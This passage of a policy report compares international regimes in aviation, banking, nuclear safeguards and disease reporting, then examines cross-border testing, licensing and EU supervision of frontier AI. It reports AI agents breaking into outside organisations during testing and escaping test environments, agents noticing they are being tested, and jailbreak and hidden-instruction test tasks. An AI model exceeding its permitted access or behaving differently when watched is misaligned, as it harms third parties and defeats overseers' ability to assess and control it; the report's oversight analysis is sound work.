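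Majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing for the design and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since two compliant aircraft had crashed in under five months.

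European approval had added little protection. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) said in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS to it as a novel or critical function during the original review. A second regulator that sees only what the manufacturer and the first regulator choose to flag tends to miss whatever they missed. ICAO's audits could not have made up for this, because they test whether a state has a working oversight system, not whether a particular approval was right.

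Other states then stopped deferring to the FAA. By custom the certifying country takes the lead in grounding an aircraft, but China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA (CAPA – Centre for Aviation). The FAA had at first seen "no basis" for a grounding (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019), and it was the last regulator to act (Levin, Ryan and Philip, *Last to ground the Max a Year Ago, FAA’s global status shaken*, 2020). Within two weeks of the second crash, Europe and Canada had decided to review Boeing's changes themselves, which Reints interpreted as a lack of trust in the FAA (*Canadian and European Regulators to Certify Boeing 737 Max Changes*, 2019). When the FAA ended the grounding after 20 months, foreign regulators waited until they had checked its work (Reuters, *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX*).

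When EASA took a second look, it reviewed the whole flight control system and found faults, including wiring that could have caused the same kind of dive without any error in MCAS. The original certification should have eliminated that risk. But the review took more than 20 months and required a large staff of specialists, which few countries have.

Proposals for aviation-style certification of AI models need to address this weakness in mutual recognition. In aviation, the damage was limited because each state controls its own airspace and could ban the aircraft within hours. A state cannot do the same with an AI agent that reaches its servers from abroad.

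### Bank capital rules without legal force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes minimum standards for banks. Banking has no equivalent of ICAO's treaty, and under the committee's charter its decisions have no legal force. Legislators and regulators turn the standards into law, and national supervisors (or the European Central Bank, for the largest banks in the euro area) apply them.

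The central standard requires a bank's common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, with a further buffer of 2.5%. The weights make safer assets count for less. A loan of €100 with a weight of 50% counts as €50, so the 4.5% minimum requires €2.25 of equity. A country can therefore keep the 4.5% minimum but require less equity by lowering the weights. Banks that calculate weights with their own models can also lower them, so in 2017 the Basel Committee set a floor for these banks' total risk-weighted assets at 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

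Since 2012, teams from other Basel Committee members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and published one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2014 the United States received the second grade, "largely compliant", for its capital rules. The European Union received the third, "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted many derivative contracts from a capital charge. The EU kept that exemption when it rewrote its rules a decade later. Other members could criticise it but had no agreed penalty to impose.

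The EU and the United States still depart from the standards. The EU has applied most of the 2017 package since January 2025, with lighter treatment of some corporate loans and mortgages for a transitional period. It has postponed the part on trading risks twice, to January 2027, largely because the United States had not acted. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, which would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned against it, the regulators backed down, and there was still no final rule at the end of 2025. Common standards are vulnerable to such delays when their effectiveness depends on the least compliant member, because a delay by one large member gives the others a reason to wait.

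Meeting the Basel standards does not guarantee that a bank is safe. Credit Suisse reported an equity ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022, well above the minimum, and collapsed in March 2023 when its customers lost confidence. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, failed the same month. American regulators had exempted banks of its type from the Basel liquidity rule in 2019. They could do this because the Basel Committee's standards apply only to internationally active banks.

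Finance also has tougher instruments. Since 1991, American law has made a foreign bank's entry depend largely on how well its home country supervises it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks abroad then treat business from those countries with more suspicion, so being listed costs a country money in a way that a poor Basel grade does not.

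### Why nuclear energy has two divisions

Nuclear energy has separate systems for preventing weapons diversion and reactor accidents. International inspectors check whether governments are diverting material into weapons, while states are almost entirely responsible for preventing meltdowns at their own reactors.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their nuclear material. Each state keeps accounts and reports them. IAEA inspectors then check the books against their own measurements, seals and cameras. For each plant and accounting period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

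MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped out − closing stock.

The result would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing had been stolen. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors need to know how large a gap matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The IAEA also aims to detect a diversion of ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month.

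These thresholds make the rule precise, but it is still hard to enforce. Suppose a plant processes 7,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%. The uncertainty is 70 kg, almost nine significant quantities, so accounting alone could miss enough plutonium for several bombs. Enforcement therefore also requires cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking.

Accounts are also useless for material that a state never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In 2022 about 134 states had it in force alongside full safeguards, and the IAEA could conclude for 74 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the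 rest, it could conclude this only about the declared material.

Between 1991 and 2011 the agency's board found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The agency cannot force a state to comply, but its board can refer cases to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. By November 2025 it could no longer verify where that material was.

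National regulators license and inspect nuclear reactors. The IAEA publishes safety standards, but they bind only states that agree to them. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, report on the safety of their own plants every three years and answer questions from other parties. The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts, but only by invitation, and a separate convention requires early warning of accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders. None of these arrangements produces a published compliance score comparable to ICAO's.

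Governments can easily neglect reviews that happen only at their invitation. In 2007, an IAEA mission recommended that Japan clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. Japan had not hosted a follow-up mission before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to upgrade existing reactors, but the United States and others resisted it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

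The two systems differ mainly because governments have different motives. Inspectors have to catch states that want a bomb, and such a state's own regulator cannot be trusted to report it. But no government wants its own reactor to melt down. Its people would suffer first, so other states have some reason to trust its efforts, even though fallout can cross borders. The systems also differ because inspectors can weigh plutonium, while the quality of a plant's management is a matter of judgement that foreign experts may dispute.

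Frontier AI has features of both reactor safety and the diversion of nuclear material. A government does not want a model developed on its territory to escape and damage its own hospitals, which argues for national oversight and peer review. But a government with a rival is also tempted to skip safety tests, which calls for inspectors like those who check for diversion. A design that treats AI safety purely as reactor safety will therefore tend to fail where competition between states is strongest.

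### The duty to report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which 196 states have accepted, cover events that spread too fast for any inspection programme to follow. National authorities detect and report these events. The World Health Organization (WHO) hosts the negotiations and coordinates the response.

A fixed procedure determines when a local outbreak becomes an international matter. The national authority has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent event. It must always notify the WHO of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, it considers four questions to decide whether to notify.

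1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state has 24 hours to notify the WHO. The WHO may also act on press reports or other unofficial information and ask the state to confirm them within 24 hours. Its director-general, advised by an expert committee, decides whether to declare an international emergency.

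Countries face no penalty for reporting outbreaks late. China told the WHO about SARS in February 2003, three months after the first cases. That delay helped bring about the present regulations, which did not prevent a similar problem with Covid-19. The WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for confirmation the next day and got an answer on 3 January, after the deadline. The WHO estimates that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

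Some states report outbreaks late because they have not detected them. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but health authorities did not identify it until March 2014. States rate their own capacities every year, and the world average has recently been around 65%. Outside evaluations are voluntary.

Other governments have good reason to fear the consequences of reporting. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Under the International Health Regulations, states are supposed to avoid unnecessary travel restrictions, but nobody can enforce this. A government that saw this happen might well wait for more data before reporting a new variant.

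In June 2024, states agreed to amend the International Health Regulations. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and require each state to designate an authority to carry out the regulations. They also set up a committee that helps with implementation but cannot punish anyone. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them that July, citing sovereignty. The United States then left the WHO in January 2026, with no formal penalty. The regulations thus lost much of their influence over a country with one of the world's largest capacities for detecting disease.

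### When national enforcement works

| Regime | Who writes the rule | Who applies it | Who checks the state | What follows failure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO | National aviation authorities | ICAO auditors; the FAA for access to American routes | Published score; no new American routes | Average score of 69% in 2025 |
| Bank capital | Basel Committee | National and EU supervisors | Teams from other members | Published grade | 2014: US largely compliant, EU materially non-compliant |
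| Nuclear safeguards | States, by treaty and agreements with the IAEA | National accounting systems | IAEA inspectors | Referral to the Security Council; loss of nuclear trade | Six states in breach from 1991 to 2011; Iran again in 2025 |
| Reactor safety | IAEA, without binding force | National regulators | Other states; foreign experts by invitation | Criticism | No published score |
| Outbreaks | WHO member states | National health authorities | Self-assessment; voluntary outside evaluation | No penalty | Average self-rating around 65% |

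These five arrangements are too few and too different to prove much, but national enforcement of international rules seems to have worked best when outsiders could measure compliance, states that failed to comply risked losing access to a market, and states faced audits that had consequences. For AI, the first two conditions are beginning to emerge, but the third does not exist.

AI's closest equivalent to the nuclear regime's "significant quantity" is a threshold of training compute. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the level that emerged as a trigger for extra scrutiny. Officials can estimate the compute used, at least for a large training run, from chips, electricity and time. But a fixed threshold works better for plutonium, because 8 kg will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance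 falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, so increasingly capable models can stay under a FLOP threshold. Governments could lower the threshold over time, but it would then cover many more developers. Rules about what a model can do would stay useful for longer, but there is no agreed unit for dangerous capability and no way to measure it as simply as inspectors weigh plutonium.

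Market access looks more promising at first. Countries that export nuclear equipment generally refuse to sell to states without full safeguards, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would likewise limit advanced chip imports to states whose regulation an international agency has certified. Chip supply is also more concentrated than nuclear supply. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

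This would put pressure on states that import chips, much as the FAA puts pressure on Thailand, but hardly any on the United States, which controls much of the supply. Nobody could have given the FAA a Category 2 rating in 2019 either, but other regulators could keep out aircraft it had certified. The EU has a comparable power over AI because the Commission can restrict a model on the European market, which matters to a company that wants European customers. That power would not have protected the Australian health department, because OpenAI's agent did not need permission to enter.

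No international body audits how well a state oversees its AI developers. The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues describe might do so. They name ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force as precedents, and warn that it would struggle to attract members and keep up with changing risks. ICAO's method could transfer more easily than the IAEA's, because its auditors examine a government and would not need access to models or data centres. They could check whether the national testing institute has a legal right of access, whether it employs enough qualified people, and whether anyone fixes the problems it finds. Such an audit would miss a single bad approval, as it would have missed the approval of MCAS. It would also need to be backed by a penalty, and the states best placed to impose one are the host states that the auditors would most need to examine.

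## Testing frontier models

Testing a frontier model involves choosing what to measure, building the test, getting access to the model, running the test, interpreting the result and acting on it. Cooperation between countries helps most with building tests and interpreting results. Developers can grant access voluntarily, but only states and the EU have the legal authority to compel it or to make a developer act on a result. Whether countries can decide together what to measure depends on the danger being tested for, because some tests draw on secrets that governments will not share.

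### What to measure and how to build the test

A useful test for biological danger has to target the steps where amateurs trying to make a weapon usually fail. Much of the knowledge about those steps is classified, and a detailed public test would help the amateurs. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American legislation, lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the federal resources that no company can replicate. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the executive order of June 2026 provides for the National Security Agency to administer classified benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for hacking. An international team could use only what every member's security service agreed to share. National bodies will therefore probably be better at testing for weapons and hacking dangers, though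 close allies can work together. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release.

Tests for fraud, leaks of personal data or agents that evade control require less secret information and benefit more from shared measures. OpenAI wants governments to agree on how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. It argues that without shared measures, developers may feel more pressure to race.

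Testers from several countries also catch flaws that one team would miss. The same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Translating an English test literally is not enough. For example, English names left in a translated prompt make the test less effective, as Vij, Chua and colleagues note in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

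Technical standards for this work are new and voluntary. The American standards agency NIST published a draft on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. In July an international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance, which builds on the American document. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and log results. It also covers capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. The guidance is mainly for independent evaluators. Work on agents, which are harder to test, is still to come.

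### What governments may demand from developers

American developers submit their models for testing by choice. The June order encourages early access for "trusted partners" as well as access for the government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The framework that the White House finalised in August tests models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Biological and chemical tests therefore seem to depend on the separate agreements between five developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

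That center is poorly placed to reassure other governments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Both outlets carried the same Associated Press story, which refers to the center as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for the same body.

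OpenAI proposes mandatory evaluation by the center for the most capable models before their public release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the center missed a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious interest in these limits on the center. The deadline rule is important because it would allow developers to release untested models whenever Congress underfunded the center.

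The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. The British government set it up in 2023 without statutory powers, and its access has depended on good relations with developers.

The EU has stronger powers on paper. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or by other means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers still do most of the testing and the Commission checks on them, so the EU does not have a routine government test before release.

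China's 2023 rules require a security assessment of generative AI services that could sway public opinion, and oblige providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. A 2024 technical document calls for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Most of these risks concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and infringement of others' rights, so a model could do well on the questions and still be good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public.

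The EU and China therefore have the most leverage over developers that want to serve their public. That leverage may come too late for a model that is dangerous inside its developer's test environment, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face.

### What happened when institutes tested together

The network behind the July guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, which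 now concentrates on the science of measurement and has no authority over developers. Its American member said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026).

Members have published three joint exercises. In the pilot, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The reading score combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

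| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension | Set-up for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The gap in mathematics arose because the institutes' software set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers in different ways. The institutes discovered these differences by exchanging code and logs. The gap in reading came from the extra time the American team had spent getting a good performance out of the model, not from a mistake.

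Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. If scores on that test varied between countries as they did in reading, the same model would need the safeguards in the United States but not in the other two countries. The tester who tries hardest gives the most useful warning about a dangerous capability, but a government that wants to protect a domestic developer has a reason to try less hard. Common standards therefore need to specify a minimum effort at elicitation as well as the test questions.

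In its second exercise, in early 2025, the network tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones on their own systems. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards in other languages were mostly slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, and were weakest against jailbreaks.

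Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades at first looked fairly consistent across languages. Human speakers then checked them and found errors, especially in languages with little training data such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The network also ran hacking tests on Mistral Large, and saved time by agreeing on prompts beforehand rather than reconciling results afterwards.

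The third exercise, in July 2025, switched from testing chat to testing agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which institutes translated from English into eight languages. Some tasks gave the agent a harmful instruction directly, and others hid a malicious one in a file or web page that the agent had to read. On average across the languages, one of the two models tested behaved safely in 46% of tasks and the other in 23%.

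Small differences between languages mean little with so few tasks. If each task is an independent trial, the standard error of a 46% pass rate is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. Grading adds more uncertainty. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, and the graders were usually more lenient than the reviewers. In one task, the user wanted to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both graders classified the request as benign. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, so nobody from India's government was there to help with Telugu or Hindi.

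In a separate strand on hacking, the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia gave two open-source models 119 tasks from two benchmarks and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and more randomness in the output lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Institutes that use the same benchmark and scoring may therefore get comparable results without matching every setting. But they need to run each task more than once, because on the easier benchmark one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Two institutes that ran each task only once could easily get different results.

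All three exercises relied heavily on models that anyone could download. Governments can therefore learn a lot from them about how to run and interpret tests, but very little about whether institutes would share access to an unreleased model.

### Accepting another state's results

Chemical regulators have a working form of mutual recognition. Under a 1981 OECD decision, a participating country must accept safety data from another if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories in their own countries to check that they comply. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical.

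Under a similar arrangement for AI, one state's institute would test a model by an agreed method and report the exact version, the access it had, the settings, the effort it put into elicitation and the results. A second state would accept the report instead of repeating the test, and would decide what to do under its own law. This division makes sense because states want tests for different decisions. In advice summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, the French institute tells evaluators to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The second state would also need the right to repeat or observe some tests, because the joint exercises show how easily competent teams get different scores.

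A chemical is the same substance in every country, but developers update models often and sell them in different forms. The pilot's testers listed model compression and hosting hardware among the things that can change results. A digital fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could prove that two institutes had the same model, but not whether the product had the same filters and tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the whole application, because that is what people use. A recognised result would then have to lapse when the developer made an important change to the model or the product around it.

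Institutes can differ as much in their access to a model as in the version they test. An institute that can switch off safeguards and examine a model's internal workings may find abilities that an institute with an ordinary account cannot. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluators, treats open-ended queries as the minimum and access to the internals as the ideal. Two institutes could both report that a model is safe when only one had enough access to test it properly.

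Recognition also requires that other states be able to check a test, but disclosing its contents can make the results unreliable. If test questions end up in training data, a model may have been trained on the answers, or its developer may have trained it to refuse exactly those prompts. The datasets from the second exercise are public. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous material and details of successful jailbreaks. Foreign governments would have to trust the withheld part without checking it. Institutes could exchange some secret questions under confidentiality agreements, though this is easier for questions about fraud than for questions about pathogens.

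Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases in English where one agent seemed aware of the simulation, and five for the other. One agent invented personal data for a fake application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A test can overstate the risk if an agent misbehaves because it detects that nothing is real, or understate it if the agent behaves well because it detects that it is being watched. More realistic test environments should reduce this error. But if every state accepted results from one environment, a model that recognised it would distort the results for all of them. Some duplication between institutes is therefore worth funding, much as Europe's second review of the 737 MAX was.

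For now, mutual recognition looks feasible between institutes with similar access for repeated, unclassified tests. A government should be slower to accept another's assurance that a model cannot help build a weapon, because it cannot see the test and the host state may want a reassuring answer.

### States that host no developer

Kenya hosts no frontier developer but has an institute in the network. In the third exercise, it wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and it also translated material and reviewed answers in Kiswahili. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found no case of Kenya running a model itself. Canada has no documented runs either, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, and both countries may have chosen their roles.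 The United States took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

A country that contributes only questions and translations cannot repeat a test when a new version of a model appears or investigate a danger that others ignore. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise and get direct access to models, with access guaranteed for several years afterwards. Their wider survey of African projects suggests that lack of hardware is only part of the problem. One medical evaluation that used scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but a team in Barcelona designed it and analysed the results.

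Frontier agents cost more to test. In the hacking strand, the institutes allowed ten attempts at each of 119 tasks and up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, so one baseline could use almost 3 billion tokens. Small institutes will have to choose their tests carefully or share the cost.

States that don't host a frontier developer usually can't test a model until the developer has already decided to release it. Testing can still help them. A health ministry can find out whether a model gives dangerous advice in a local language before hospitals buy it, and a bank regulator can warn about a type of fraud that the model makes easier. If the weights are public, a local team can also examine the model's internals without the developer's permission. But these tests don't protect a country from a model that only its developer uses, so the country depends on the host state to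 test such models.

### One shared test centre

A single international centre could pool scarce engineers and spare developers from answering the same questions ten times. It would apply one method to every model, so most of the disagreements in the pilot would disappear. States without developers could take part on equal terms. The centre might also be more credible than a national institute that answers to politicians, which matters now that American officials report informally to the White House. Coordination has some support in both China and the United States. The China-based World Internet Conference calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence, and OpenAI thinks the existing network could help governments judge whether agreed safeguards are working.

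The disadvantages of an international centre are greatest for the most dangerous models. A centre that held unreleased models from competing companies would be an exceptional target for spies, and a containment failure there could affect everybody. Intelligence agencies would not give a mixed international staff their best weapons-related tests, so the centre might be weakest where mistakes would do the most harm. The United States and China would have to let each other's nationals near their leading models, or accept a centre that excluded one of them. If every country relied on a single testing method, they would all miss the same problems.

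A centre limited to released models and unclassified tests would avoid most of these problems. National institutes would continue to do the classified work before release, and those that trusted each other enough could exchange observers. The network could host such a centre without new powers, since its members already share methods and two open-source testing platforms. Kenya could then run its own fraud tasks on a new model within days of release, instead of waiting for Singapore to run them.

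## Licensing developers and approving models

A test result restrains a developer only if someone has the authority to act on it. Proposals for "AI licensing" often fail to distinguish between three permissions that a government might withhold. A licence to develop lets a company train large models, or carry out one planned training run. Approval to release lets it make a finished model available to the public. Permission to sell applies to a single market.

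| Permission | What it covers | Who can withhold it | What a refusal leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to develop | A company, a data centre or a planned training run | The state that hosts the company or its data centres | Training in another state |
| Approval to release | One model, before its public release | The state with legal authority over the developer | Use inside the company |
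| Permission to sell | A model or product in one market | Any state whose customers the developer wants | Use and sale everywhere else |

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, so only a licence to develop would clearly have covered them. Foreign governments are least able to withhold this kind of permission.

### Why states keep the power to refuse

No worldwide body can forbid a company to train or release a model. A refusal needs penalties behind it, or the company can ignore it. The company also needs a court where it can challenge the refusal, since a mistaken one could cost it billions. And somebody has to answer for a mistaken approval, as the American aviation regulator had to answer to Congress after the 737 MAX crashes. International organisations have no officers to enforce their decisions and are generally immune from national courts, so a developer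 that one of them wrongly blocked might be unable to sue.

The EU can penalise developers because its members gave it a court as well as regulators. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before imposing a fine. It must also give the developer access to its file, though normally only a few named outside lawyers and experts may see the unredacted documents. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and the Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or raise it. A global licensing body would need a similar court and procedures, and governments that refuse to let outsiders rule on their companies are unlikely to create them.

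### How the EU divides supervision

The AI Act imposes duties on developers and lets regulators act against those that neglect them, but it does not require a licence to train a general-purpose model or approval to release one. The Commission, through its AI Office, is solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

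This split makes sense because a general-purpose model reaches all 27 member states at once, while a bank's lending software already has a national supervisor that knows banking. If each state investigated the general-purpose model separately, they would repeat the same difficult work and might reach different results. The European Union gives similar reasons in the recitals to its July 2026 amendments. It justifies central supervision by the reach and impact of AI systems linked to general-purpose models, and it justifies exceptions by existing sectoral supervision.

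Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The office already supervised AI systems whose developer had also built the underlying model. It now also supervises systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises a small company's tutoring app that runs on the same OpenAI model. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists border control authorities and financial institutions among the exceptions that remain under national supervision.

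The AI Office can also inspect the systems in its remit, remotely or on site, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Commission is now responsible for the independent check that some of these systems need before sale. This is the closest EU law comes to prior approval of AI above the national level, though it applies to finished systems and not to the models underneath. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, and the office has four months to tell them whether it will, which may be adequate for a biased hiring tool but is far too slow for an escaped agent.

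The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that technical standards and national supervisory frameworks were late, which made compliance harder than expected. Its amendments postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The AI Office's new powers over AI systems and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models both applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

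The AI Office is also short of people. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It can draw on 60 outside experts, whose tasks include warning it about systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Omnibus requires the Commission to provide enough permanent technical staff, which suggests that lawmakers were worried about capacity. Central supervision of general-purpose models easily passes subsidiarity's necessity test, but its added value depends on whom the AI Office can hire.

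### The first investigations

Under the European Commission's procedural rules, the AI Office may request access to a model's weights and its hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also tell the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has provisionally found that the developer broke the law.

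OpenAI and Anthropic will probably be the first to test these powers. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

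On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

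The AI Act exempts research, which creates a legal difficulty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from its test environment. Some lawyers think the exemption places testing outside the law. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

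The second reading seems more sensible as policy, though a court may not agree. Both companies already sell powerful models in the EU and have a duty to assess and reduce those models' risks. A broad exemption would suspend that duty during testing, when a developer knows least about what a new model will do. But even the second reading appears to apply only if the company has a model on the EU market. A developer that sold nothing there could have the same escape, with the same victims in Europe, without having to explain it to the Commission.

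### How far a market reaches

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This lets the EU bind American frontier developers even though it has few of its own. The same approach worked for the EU's privacy law, which affected company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI notes that American developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

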